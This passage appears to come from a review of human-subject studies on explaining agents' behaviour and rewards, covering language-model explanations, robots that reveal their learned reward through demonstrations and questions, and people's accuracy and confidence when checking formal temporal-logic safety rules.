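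| Unneeded object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Needed object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four cases | 65% | 27% |

The differences were significant in every case. People who saw the expected scenes were also more satisfied (p ≈ 0.004), trusted the system more (p ≈ 0.03) and reported less mental effort (p ≈ 0.0001). They took about as long as the others, roughly three and a half minutes per case. The rise in trust is a little odd, because everyone had watched the agents perform badly four times. Some of it may be trust in the error reports, which became more helpful.

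### Does the explanation contain the answer?

In the coffee study, the agents had trained in a world where nothing moved, so a picture of what they expected closely resembled the world before the change. Participants could find the answer by comparing two images. The text in the grid study named the dangerous shape, which was what participants needed to know for the next prediction. Explaining why a program favours one goal in Sokoban also nearly reveals that goal. When an explanation answers the question this directly, people can easily notice that it has helped them.

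But this can't be the whole reason. The images from GANterfactual-RL also pointed to the answer, because the object that mattered to the agent was often the one that changed as people moved the slider. Reward bars showed much of what participants were tested on, yet ratings hardly changed. A large benefit doesn't guarantee better ratings either, since GANterfactual-RL raised scores by 0.85 points out of 3 (28% of the maximum) but satisfaction fell.

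A more promising explanation is that people could check their answers in some studies but not in others. In the coffee study, people who found a missing object by comparing the images could see that their answer fitted, and those without the expected scene probably knew they were guessing. The participants who predicted the agent's route learned the right answers as they went. People who judged Pac-Man agents from altered images had no such check, so a wrong idea about an agent's objective could seem as convincing as the right one.

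This fits most of these results, though Boggess and colleagues' study of agent teams is a partial exception. Participants in that study knew their scores before they rated the explanations, but rated the more helpful summary only slightly higher. Nobody has tested the idea directly, but an experiment could do so by giving everyone the same explanations and telling only half of the participants whether their answers were right.

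### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation whether or not it has correctly identified what the agent is doing. Researchers can therefore compare explanations that look equally good but differ in accuracy.

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to summarize an agent's overall behaviour. A program describes what the agent sees and does in 50 games, and the model condenses these descriptions into a short text. For example, the text might state that the agent turns towards the nearest key or door as soon as it sees one. People preferred these texts to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos and identified agents at least as well from the texts as from the videos. Their preference didn't show whether the texts improved identification or only matched it.

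Preferences were less reliable in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The agents in this study search a grid of rooms for disaster victims. Some remove rubble and rescue victims as soon as they find them, and others explore every room first. Zhang and colleagues imitate the agent's behaviour with a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. For each move, they give a language model the questions and answers that led to it. If these are all about unexplored rooms, the model can infer that the agent is exploring.

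They compared these explanations with three others: one the language model generated from examples of the agent's behaviour without the decision tree, a plain list of the tree's rules, and one written by a human expert. The 29 participants watched an agent move and predicted its next action, first without an explanation and then with one. In separate questions, they rated which of two explanations was more helpful for understanding the agent's next action.

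| Tree-based explanation compared with | Prediction | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation from examples of behaviour | Better (p < 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.28) |
| Plain list of rules | Better (p < 0.01) | Preferred (p < 0.001) |
| Human expert's explanation | No clear difference (p = 0.455) | Expert's preferred (p < 0.001) |

Predictions were also significantly better with the tree-based explanation than with none. Zhang and colleagues assign the odds ratios for these improvements to different comparisons in the main text and the appendix, so the size of each improvement is uncertain. In both versions, the tree-based explanation has a larger advantage over the explanation from examples than over no explanation. The explanation from examples therefore probably didn't help people predict at all, but they rated it about as helpful as the tree-based one.

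An analysis of explanations by the language model GPT-4 suggests why. When a move could have come from either kind of agent, GPT-4 tended to describe a rescuer unless it had the decision tree. In 20 such cases where the agent was exploring, GPT-4 never identified the strategy from examples of behaviour, but it did so 18 times with the tree. A reader who sees an agent heading for a room has no obvious reason to doubt a well-written sentence about rescuing someone there. By contrast, readers can easily see that a list of rules is hard to read, and when explanations were compared with such a list, preferences and predictions agreed.

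Participants who doubted an explanation didn't always rate it lower. In interviews, some acknowledged that the explanation from examples didn't match the agent's strategy, but still liked it as much or more because it could have been true of another agent.

The preference for the expert's text is harder to interpret. Only 16 pairs of predictions differed between the expert's explanation and the tree-based one, too few to show that the two explanations were equally helpful. People may have preferred the expert's text for its style, or it may have had a real advantage that the test missed.

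Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to mark false information or faulty reasoning in the explanations. They found no significant link between marked and actual errors, and concluded that people can't reliably detect them. The estimate is too imprecise to support so firm a conclusion. The odds of marking an error were 1.6 times as high when there was one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 10, which is consistent with anything from no ability to detect errors to considerable ability.

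## Robots that show people what reward they have learned

In the experiments with altered images and written explanations, the designers had fixed each agent's objective in advance, but a robot can also infer its reward function from a person's teaching. The person then needs to know what the robot has inferred in order to correct it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who guides a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. A learning program can't tell from these demonstrations alone whether the teacher doesn't care about the laptop or was busy with the cup. If it settles on the first interpretation, the robot may later carry coffee right past the laptop, and a teacher who thinks the lesson worked has no reason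 to give more demonstrations.

### Testing whether a teacher knows the reward

Sanneman and Shah proposed their four tests with such teachers in mind. The tests cover the reward's features and the behaviour that follows from them. In the fourth, people give the best demonstration they can, and their score is one minus normalised regret. Regret is how much less reward their demonstration gets than the best possible one.

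Suppose the parcel robot, which loses 1 point per second and 20 per close pass, can also go through a lobby. That route takes 55 seconds and passes one person, so it is worth −75. The direct route is still worth −100 and the detour −70. Someone who demonstrates the lobby route has a regret of 5 points. Dividing by the 30 points between the best and worst routes puts this on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − 5/30 ≈ 0.83

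People with different beliefs about the penalty for a close pass would do as follows:

| Believed penalty | Route demonstrated | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Direct | −100 | 0 |
| 10 points | Lobby | −75 | 0.83 |
| 100 points | Detour | −70 | 1 |

The last person overestimates the penalty fivefold but still gets full marks, because the detour is best for any penalty above 15 points. The second person's estimate is much closer to the true penalty but loses marks. On a test of the weights, the second person would score higher than the last.

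Scores from real participants also divide in this way. The doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) reports an experiment that used the four tests. A factor analysis, which groups scores that rise and fall together, produced two components. Feature alignment is how closely a person's features and weights match the robot's, and policy alignment is how closely the behaviour they would choose matches the robot's.

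### Fuller explanations and heavier workloads

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared a broad range of explanations for rewards with different numbers of features. As the number of features rose, people understood the reward less well and reported a heavier workload. Giving people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity. Abstractions, which group related features, were the next most effective. For the parcel robot, an abstraction might combine a corridor's width and the number of people in it into "crowding".

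Participants' reports only partly agreed with their test results. They reported a heavier workload with full or nearly full information and a lighter one with abstractions. When the reward was complex, they also rated abstractions more highly, although direct information taught the reward at least as well. The ratings matched the tests better for the remaining explanations, which taught people less than abstractions did.

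Someone can find a long list of reward weights tiring and still know that they have learned it, so reporting a heavy workload is not the same as reporting poor understanding. Workload is also a poor substitute for a test, since an explanation can be easy to take in because it is clear or because it leaves out most of the reward.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, looked for a way to calculate this trade-off before showing an explanation to anyone. They generate abstractions automatically by maximising

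informativeness − β × complexity

Informativeness is the number of bits an abstraction keeps about the reward, and complexity is the number of bits it keeps about the situation. A higher β gives coarser groups. A third measure, distortion, is the error people would make if they predicted the reward from the group alone.

For example, suppose the parcel robot's corridors have zero, one, two or three people in them equally often, with penalties of 0, 20, 40 and 60 points. If an explanation gives only the average penalty for each group of corridors, the trade-off looks like this:

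| Groups | Complexity | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 and 3 people separately | 2 bits | 0 points |
| 0–1 and 2–3 people | 1 bit | 10 points |
| All corridors together | 0 bits | 20 points |

Sanneman and colleagues tested abstractions on people in two settings, one in which an agent moved around a grid and one in which it collected samples of different colours. People rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire filled in after a task. In both settings, complexity (how much information an explanation contained) correlated with reported workload, and distortion (how inaccurate the explanation was) correlated with how well people knew the reward's features. Distortion correlated with people's knowledge of the right behaviour only in the grid setting, so in the colour setting a more accurate explanation didn't reliably help people choose what the robot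 should do. The colour setting needed more complicated pictures to show the abstractions, and Sanneman and colleagues conclude that designers have to take care over how they draw them.

### Demonstrations that teach a reward

A robot can also explain its reward by acting on it. People infer a robot's reward by watching it, much as an inverse reinforcement learning program infers a reward function from behaviour. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) therefore proposed selecting demonstrations that make this inference easy. Their first method, which built up from simple demonstrations to more informative ones, did not significantly improve learning.

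Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then took account of what the viewer already believes. Their example is a delivery robot that loses 1 point per action and 3 points for crossing mud. In the first demonstration, it takes two extra actions to go round some mud. A viewer can compare this with the route straight through:

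cost of mud ≥ cost of two actions = 2 points

The viewer now knows that mud is bad but not how bad, and may expect the robot to avoid it however long the detour. In the second demonstration, the robot drives through the mud instead of taking four extra actions to go around it, so the penalty for crossing must be at most 4 points. This demonstration is informative because it contradicts what many people would expect after the first.

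The method chooses each demonstration like this:

1. It starts with all the sets of weights that fit the demonstrations so far.
2. It samples several of them and calculates the route that a person with each belief would expect.
3. It compares these expected routes with every demonstration the robot could give, and works out how many sets of weights each demonstration would rule out.
4. The robot gives the demonstration that rules out the most, and the process starts again.

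Standard inverse reinforcement learning skips the second step. It compares the robot's route with routes that differ from it by one initial action. Some of these are routes no sensible person would consider, such as avoiding one patch of mud and then driving through the next.

Participants had to predict the robot's behaviour in new places. Demonstrations chosen with the viewer's beliefs in mind improved predictions on difficult tests but made them worse on easy ones. Introducing the features of the reward gradually had no effect.

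Lee and colleagues also calculated how hard each test should be, based on how far the robot's behaviour would differ from what a learner expects. This measure correlated well with both performance and confidence, so people tended to be less sure on the kinds of test they did worse on. Self-reports were more informative here than in the Ms. Pac-Man study, where confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The two results are compatible, because people may recognise that one map is harder than another and lower their confidence, yet be unable to tell which of their answers to equally hard questions are wrong.

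The poorer results on easy tests suggested that the demonstrations had moved on too quickly. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) therefore added tests between the demonstrations. After a short lesson, such as the two demonstrations about mud, the learner predicts the robot's route on an unfamiliar map. If the prediction is wrong, the learner sees the right route, then another demonstration aimed at the mistake, and then more tests until they get one right.

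The program tracks many beliefs the learner might hold about the reward and updates their probabilities after every demonstration and test. If a learner drives through mud that the robot would have avoided, beliefs that mud carries only a small penalty become more probable again. The 2022 method handled such learners poorly because it treated anything it had demonstrated as learned. Adding tests and feedback reduced the regret in people's test answers by 43%.

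This teaching method doesn't depend on learners knowing whether they have understood. A learner who feels sure that mud carries only a small penalty still gets the extra demonstration, because a wrong prediction triggers it. If people could reliably judge their own understanding, the robot could save time by asking them whether the lesson was clear.

### Questions that reveal what a robot has learned

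A robot can learn a reward by showing a human teacher two trajectories, or possible movements, and asking which they prefer. It usually asks the question it expects to learn the most from. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, point out that such questions can mislead the teacher. Their example is a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. It may ask the teacher to choose between a low path that ends at the stack and a high path that ends somewhere else. The answer reveals the preferred height, but the teacher may conclude that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go.

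Their model of the teacher assumes that people expect the trajectories in a question to resemble the behaviour the robot has learned. If a feature varies between the two trajectories, the teacher takes the robot to be uncertain about it. The model describes both the question and the robot's learning by the average and standard deviation of each feature, and assumes that

probability of the question ∝ exp(−squared distance between the two descriptions)

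Suppose the robot has learned to place dishes 0 units from the stack, with no variation, and to carry them at an average height of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A question whose two paths both end at the stack and carry the dishes at heights of 0.2 and 0.8 matches this exactly, so the distance between the question and what the robot has learned is 0. If the second path ends 1 unit from the stack, the average and standard deviation of the paths' final distances from the stack both become 0.5. The squared distance between the question and what the robot has learned is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the question is e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61 times as probable as the first. A teacher who reasons this way will take the second question as a sign that the robot has not learned to stack.

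Habibian and colleagues' robot chooses questions by adding the information it expects to gain to the probability that the teacher will correctly infer what it has learned. As the robot learns, further answers give it less information, so its questions increasingly serve to show the teacher what it has learned.

They first checked whether people can tell from such questions what the robot has learned. Fifty people watched videos of a robot arm asking purely revealing questions about its height, its distance from a ball and whether it should end above a bowl. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how well the robot had learned each preference. These ratings measure understanding because they have a known right answer. People correctly gave lower scores to the preferences the robot was unsure about (p < 0.001).

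In a second experiment, ten people taught a real robot three tasks, once with purely informative questions and once with the combined method. They rated the combined questions as easier to answer, more revealing and better focused (p < 0.01 for each). Their ratings of how well the robot had learned their preferences did not differ significantly between the methods. The statistics probably overstate the certainty, though. An ordinary repeated-measures test on ten people who each tried both methods has 9 error degrees of freedom, but Habibian and colleagues report 78, which suggests they counted several answers from the same person as independent.

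Ten other people then did an experiment that used both kinds of measure. In one task, the robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on and how far back to place it, but the experimenters prevented it from learning about the cup. After twelve informative questions, participants gave middling scores to all three preferences. With the combined method, they recognised that the robot had learned about the shelf and the distance but not the cup (p < 0.001 for the difference). They also rated the combined method's questions as more interpretable (p < 0.001), so perceived and measured understanding rose together.

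The robot's choice of questions also affected when people stopped teaching it. In a dish-stacking task, participants could stop whenever they thought the robot was ready to work alone, and it was usually ready after two to four questions. People typically stopped after about six with the combined method, but with informative questions they answered all twelve and never let the robot start. Informative questions therefore left people unsure rather than falsely confident, which wasted their time but didn't lead them to use an unprepared robot.

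### Showing teachers what their feedback changed

People who teach a robot may also judge its progress by comparing its behaviour before and after their feedback. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, the experiment with side-by-side clips described earlier, 280 people taught an agent that collects coloured balls on a board with patches of lava. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for each step. In each of five rounds, participants marked the moves they disagreed with, and a program then offered them whichever of several pre-trained agents best matched their corrections.

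Three groups watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the original board, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the agents' scores differed most. A control group got every new agent automatically. The experimenters had warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

When an update made the agent worse across 18 test boards, people who watched the agent on the original board rejected the update only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. People who watched it on the most contrasting board rejected 72.7% of such updates (p = 0.0002). The researchers conclude that people often assume their feedback has helped unless a demonstration makes the harm obvious.

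The results are consistent with such an assumption but don't isolate it. The control group had no choice to make, so nobody measured what people would assume without a demonstration. The original board, where the person gave feedback, could also be misleading. In the control group, 74% of updates improved the agent on that board but only 65% improved it overall. So at least 9 of every 35 updates that failed to help overall did help on the original board. Someone who kept one of these agents may have seen a real improvement and wrongly expected it to carry over to other boards.

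The three groups were about equally satisfied with their explanations, but participants' ratings of their agents showed some sense of how good the agents were. The contrasting-board group rated its agents' skill at 3.64 out of 7, compared with 3.09 in the control group (p = 0.014), and its agents also scored higher on average (9.77 versus 8.11).

This method would be hard to use with a robot that is still learning. To find the most contrasting board, the program has to score both agents by the true reward, which the robot is trying to learn from the person.

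### Telling teachers what the robot needs to know

A robot could instead tell its teacher which part of the reward it is unsure about. Two studies from 2026 tested this with twelve people each. Their main measure, recovered reward, is how well the behaviour favoured by the learned reward scores on the true reward. It measures how well the teaching worked, which depends on the learning program as well as the teacher's understanding.

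In the first study, Merker and colleagues had people guide a real robot arm as it carried a mug. Participants knew that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. The robot had already learned from demonstrations that neglected one of these aims. Each participant then gave three new demonstrations under each of three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the movement the robot currently rated best, and after reading which aim the robot was uncertain about.

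| Guidance | Change in recovered reward | Workload (0–100) | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Robot's current movement | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Explanation in words | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

The explanation led to a significantly better reward than either alternative (p < 0.001), but the difference was only about 4% of the full range. Participants did not report a significantly lower workload with the explanation, and they did not clearly prefer it.

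Much of the gain came from how the program used the new demonstrations. After an explanation, it assumed that the teacher had concentrated on the named aim, and it learned mainly about that aim. Without this assumption, the change in reward after an explanation was −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When the program made the assumption in all three conditions, they no longer differed significantly. Merker and colleagues argue that the assumption is justified only after an explanation, because only then has the robot told people what to concentrate on. This is a good reason to use explanations, but because the gain depended largely on the assumption, the higher reward is weak evidence that people gave better demonstrations.

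Participants' own accounts of what they had emphasised are more direct evidence of what they understood. Nearly all of them named the neglected aim after an explanation, but they often named the wrong one after watching the robot's movement. Yet a movement gives people something concrete to fix, even when they misjudge what is wrong with it. As many people preferred the movement as the explanation, and one said that seeing the robot's path made it easier to find and correct flaws.

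In the second study, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026, *Asking Smarter Questions*) had people choose between pairs of simulated movements instead of guiding the arm. They separately varied the robot's starting estimate of the reward and whether participants saw a sentence that told them which aim the robot was uncertain about and asked them to focus on it. The ordinary estimate came directly from the flawed demonstrations. The improved one kept what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught aims, made no assumption about the neglected aim and gave irrelevant objects a weight near zero. With the improved estimate, the robot's questions automatically concentrated on the neglected aim.

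Everyone tried all four combinations, answering ten questions in each of two tasks. The results were:

| Measure | Improved estimate | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered reward | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Ease of answering | No clear effect (p = 0.166) | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Understanding of the questions | No clear effect (p = 0.382) | Higher (p = 0.026) |
| Sense that questions covered what mattered | No clear effect (p = 0.323) | No clear effect (p = 0.113) |
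| Workload | No clear effect (p = 0.985) | Lower (p = 0.002) |

The explanation raised both recovered reward and the ratings of ease and understanding. The improved estimate alone raised recovered reward by about as much but left all the ratings about the same. Someone with only the ratings would have kept the explanation and seen no reason to use the improved estimate. Even with the explanation, participants' final rankings of the four versions showed no significant preference. Some participants liked knowing what to look for, while others wanted to balance all the aims themselves.

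The higher understanding ratings are not surprising, because one of the two statements participants rated was "I understood what each query was trying to learn", and the explanation had just told them that. The study did not separately test whether they knew what the robot had learned so far. As in the first study, the explanation also changed how the program interpreted participants' answers, so the higher reward does not necessarily mean that they answered better.

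The flat ratings for Merker and colleagues' improved estimate fit the results of Habibian and colleagues. Both studies changed how the robot chose its questions. Only Habibian and colleagues chose questions partly for what they would reveal to the teacher, and only their participants found the new questions easier to answer and more revealing. Merker and colleagues' improved estimate made the questions more useful to the robot, but participants apparently did not notice the difference.

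## Judging whether written rules will keep an agent safe

The teachers in these experiments had to use a robot's movements, its questions or a short message to infer what it had learned. Engineers can instead write the rules an agent must follow in a formal language that gives every symbol an exact meaning. The agent's objective and limits are then explicit, so anyone who misjudges what it might do has either misread the rules or failed to work out what they allow.

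Engineers use such rules, called formal specifications, so that software can prove what a system will or won't do. Many researchers also describe them as interpretable to people. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence of this by searching one database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined temporal logic, the family of languages used for such rules, with words like "interpretable". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret the rules. Three of the 25 cited social science in support, and none had anyone except its authors try to interpret them. The search shows that researchers who make the claim rarely test it, but it doesn't show that nobody has studied the question.

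### A rule and a path on a grid

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a way to state what must be true over a period of time. Its two main operators are G ("always") and F ("at some point").

Suppose an agent starts in column 1, row 1 of a grid and moves one square per step, but not diagonally. It wins if it reaches column 5, row 1 within eight steps. It loses if it enters any of the squares around an opponent who stays in column 3, row 1. Writing x for the column, y for the row and ∧ for "and", its rule might be:

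G₂₋₆(y ≥ 3) ∧ F₀₋₈(x = 5 ∧ y = 1)

In English, the agent is always in row 3 or higher from step 2 to step 6, and it is in column 5, row 1 at some point from step 0 to step 8.

One path goes up two squares, right four and down two. It is in row 3 from step 2 to step 6 and reaches the goal at step 8, so it obeys the rule. It also stays two squares away from the opponent and wins.

That doesn't yet show that the rule is safe, because every path that obeys it has to win. Here no other path obeys it. The agent needs its first two steps to get up to row 3 and its last two to come down, which leaves just enough time to cross four columns. The rule is therefore valid, but changing two numbers can make it fail:

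| Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| G₂₋₆(y ≥ 3) ∧ F₀₋₈(x = 5 ∧ y = 1) | Valid |
| G₃₋₅(y ≥ 3) ∧ F₀₋₈(x = 5 ∧ y = 1) | Invalid, because it allows a loss |
| G₂₋₆(y ≥ 3) ∧ F₀₋₃(x = 5 ∧ y = 1) | Invalid, because no path can obey it |

Under the second rule, the agent can start by moving right, which puts it next to the opponent, and still reach row 3 by step 3 and the goal by step 8. The safe path also obeys this rule, so someone who checked only that path would wrongly approve the rule. The third rule gives the agent three steps to cross four columns.

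### Checking rules for capture the flag

Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults, in the wording of MIT News (2023), "If the robot follows these rules exactly, does it always win?" Some were volunteers from the general public, and others came from formal methods research groups. To win, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved.

Participants first learned the game and the notation and practised with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60, choosing from the three answers in the table above and rating their confidence on a five-point scale. The rules had 17 to 49 symbols and appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

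On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among three answers would give 33%. But half of the 60 cases were valid, so a person who approved every set of rules without reading it would average 50%, slightly better than the participants did.

Their errors tended to go in the same direction. People were right significantly more often than wrong when the rules were valid (d = 0.82), but wrong significantly more often than right when the rules allowed a loss (d = −1.12). The value d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. People familiar with formal methods chose the three answers in roughly the same proportions as everyone else.

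Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that people avoid the extra effort of thinking about negative cases, or stop once they have found one winning plan. An incomplete search would produce the same pattern even in someone with no inclination to approve. To reject a set of rules, a person has to find a losing path, and someone who doesn't find one will answer "valid" whether they missed it or there was none. Good scores on valid rules are therefore weak evidence that people checked them properly.

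Misreading could also contribute. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor for a related logic. Its 254 users got 23% of 2,261 answers wrong, and the two most common errors both involved taking a formula to require more than it does, for instance by assuming an "always" that isn't there. Anyone who reads rules this way will think that some allowed paths are forbidden.

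Whatever the cause, the errors are dangerous because people are approving unsafe rules, which may let the agent fail. Wrongly rejecting safe rules would only waste some time.

### The confidence of novices and experts

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to these errors. Siu and colleagues compared each person's average confidence when right with their average confidence when wrong. Confidence was higher for right answers (p = 0.005), but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.09). Ratings from 1 to 5 can't have a standard deviation much above 2, so the difference was at most about 0.2 points and probably less than 0.1.

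A p-value this low with 62 people implies that the difference was fairly consistent. Probably a little under two thirds of participants were more confident, on average, when they were right. But an employer who had a second person recheck only the low-confidence judgments would catch few more errors than by rechecking at random. The data also don't directly show how often a person's right answer has higher confidence than one of their wrong ones (discrimination), because averaging discards the individual pairs. Some of the right answers must also have been lucky approvals, which people had no reason to feel more confident about.

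The 13 people who rated themselves familiar with formal methods were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The other 49 people's confidence did differ significantly, but only slightly (p = 0.002, d = 0.12). Even if the experts' confidence had differed as consistently as the novices', a test on 13 people would have given a p of about 0.12, so these results don't show that experts have less insight into their errors than novices.

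Experts were more confident overall, and some of that confidence was justified because people who reported more familiarity tended to score higher. But the rank correlation was only 0.28, so familiarity accounted for about 8% of the variation in rank. According to MIT News, the experts did only slightly better than novices but reported far more confidence.

Some participants counted everyday arithmetic as knowledge of formal logic when they rated their familiarity with it, so the experimenters lowered ratings when a person's written explanation showed a misunderstanding like this. Familiarity predicted accuracy with both the original and the corrected ratings.

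### A format that people preferred

After the 30 cases, participants rated the three formats they had used. They tended to prefer the English text, but the differences were small. They disagreed most about the decision tree, which some found the hardest format and others the easiest. Format did not significantly affect accuracy.

Several participants said that unfamiliar symbols held them back. The English version replaced every symbol with words, yet people weren't clearly better at judging it, so symbols were probably not the main obstacle. People may have noticed that the English was easier to read and wrongly assumed that reading was the hard part. In the grid example, the English translation is easy to follow but doesn't state that the agent could begin by moving right.

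### Checking one path and checking them all

People do much better when they only have to check one sequence of events. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested people on linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of STL whose operators have no time limits. They began the project after a roboticist made a mistake explaining the logic in a talk and the audience didn't notice. Their participants were students taking a logic course and 29 researchers who already knew the logic. Greenman and colleagues didn't ask the researchers to rate their own expertise, partly because a rating at the end might only reflect how people thought they had done.

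In one task, people saw a formula and a sequence of coloured lights, and said whether the sequence satisfied the formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found that right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in almost every case. The exception was a group of eleven students who thought aloud as they worked, whose right answers did not significantly outnumber their wrong ones on sequences that broke the formula. Siu and colleagues see a parallel with the affirmation bias in their own study.

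The parallel is weak because nine of the 14 errors that Greenman and colleagues classified for these students came from misreading "until". In this logic, "red until blue" requires blue to come on eventually, but the students accepted sequences in which it never did. This misreading can only make people accept sequences they should reject, so it looks like a bias towards approval even if there is none.

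Writing rules was harder than reading them. The researchers made errors in 15% of their translations from formulas into English and 28% of those from English into formulas. The students' error rates were about 24% and 47%. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports the same order among 24 people reached through a research symposium on such logics. They were wrong on 8% of questions about single sequences, 20% of descriptions and 34% of the formulas they wrote.

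Beginners can also understand short formulas. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic did well at reading and writing simple queries about how a simulated car behaves, although some ignored the constraints in a query. None of these tasks requires people to consider every path that a set of rules allows. Capture the flag does, which is probably the main reason its scores were low, though the students and researchers also had more training and, on the questions about single sequences, only two answers to choose from.

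### How far the results apply

Siu and colleagues don't claim to have measured how well people would check real robots. The task was new to everyone, including the experts, who normally use software for the checking and rarely do it by hand. Training might help, although they cite earlier work by Vinter on another formal language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Real operators would also know their system and have some idea of how often its rules are faulty.

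Participants had little at stake. They received $5, about 67 cents for each right answer and a $25 bonus for the highest score, so approving a dangerous set of rules cost them no more than rejecting a safe one. If missing a failure had cost them more, they might have searched longer or rejected more sets of rules when in doubt.

In other ways the experiment was easier than real work. No set of rules was longer than a paragraph, the opponents stood still, and winning was a precise goal, whereas a real owner may want something as vague as "be careful around cyclists". The experiment had right answers only because a program could work them out, and when a program can do that, nobody needs a person to check the rules. People are most needed when their intentions are hard to write down, and the rules are unlikely to be easier to check in those cases.

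### Making people show their work

The same laboratory then tried to make people search harder. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) gave each of 55 people ten sets of rules for a simpler game, in which one agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. The rules used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols. People judged each set "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

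A control group read the rules and answered. Two other groups had to draw paths first, a teaching method called active learning. They had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rules before answering "valid", or one losing path that obeyed the rules before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program rejected any path that broke the rules.

| Group | People analysed | Accuracy | Average time |
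|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 15 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths with feedback | 15 | 67% | 40 minutes |

These figures exclude four people who thought aloud and eight who had evidently given up. The groups' scores did not differ significantly, even though those who drew paths took about twice as long. But with so few people, the true effect of drawing paths with feedback could be anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16.

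Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 45% in the first study, but most of the difference comes from having two answer options instead of three. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it in about 30% of cases here and 18% in the first study. The affirmation bias did not clearly recur, since accuracy no longer depended significantly on whether the rules were valid. However, the second study collected less than a quarter as many responses, so it could have missed a moderate bias.

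Without feedback, 34% of the paths people submitted broke the rules, sometimes by a single step and sometimes because the person had ignored a whole clause. When the rules were invalid, people who wrongly approved them were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules than people who correctly rejected them. Someone can draw three winning paths that obey the rules without noticing that the rules also allow a losing one. Some people who correctly rejected the rules may have relied on a losing path that the rules actually prohibited, in which case their scores overstated their understanding.

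One participant used a more promising strategy, imagining that the robot wanted to be caught and looking for a way the rules would allow that. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software find and display them. They also wonder whether lawyers and compliance officers, who look for loopholes professionally, would do better than experts in logic.

Confidence was again uninformative, because it did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any of the three groups. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident both when they were right (correlation 0.32) and when they were wrong (0.53). Only seven participants rated themselves familiar with formal methods, too few to show whether experts' confidence is less informative than novices'.

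Feedback may have changed how people felt more than how well they did. Of the fourteen participants who wrote that the task had confused or frustrated them, eight had drawn paths without feedback, five were in the control group, and only one had received feedback. Yet accuracy was almost the same with and without feedback. The comments were voluntary, so some people may have been confused and not mentioned it.

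### Replacing formulas with examples

People may notice that a rule is wrong when they see what it produces. In a study of box packing, *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025), 35 people looked at eight arrangements of coloured objects that followed 12 rules. They then made eight arrangements with the same patterns, described the patterns in their own words and finally wrote them in a formal language. A program also inferred rules from their arrangements. The average share of the 12 rules that each method captured was:

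| Source of the rules | Rules captured |
|---|---|
| Inferred from people's arrangements | 92% |
| Written in people's own words | 61% |
| Written in the formal language | 28% |

The program then made one new arrangement from the inferred rules and another from the rules the person had written formally. People agreed that the first matched their own patterns and disagreed that the second did (p < 0.001 for each). They had written incomplete rules but could tell that the result was wrong. Some of the omissions may reflect impatience with a new notation. The arrangement from the inferred rules also always appeared on the left, and this could have influenced the ratings.

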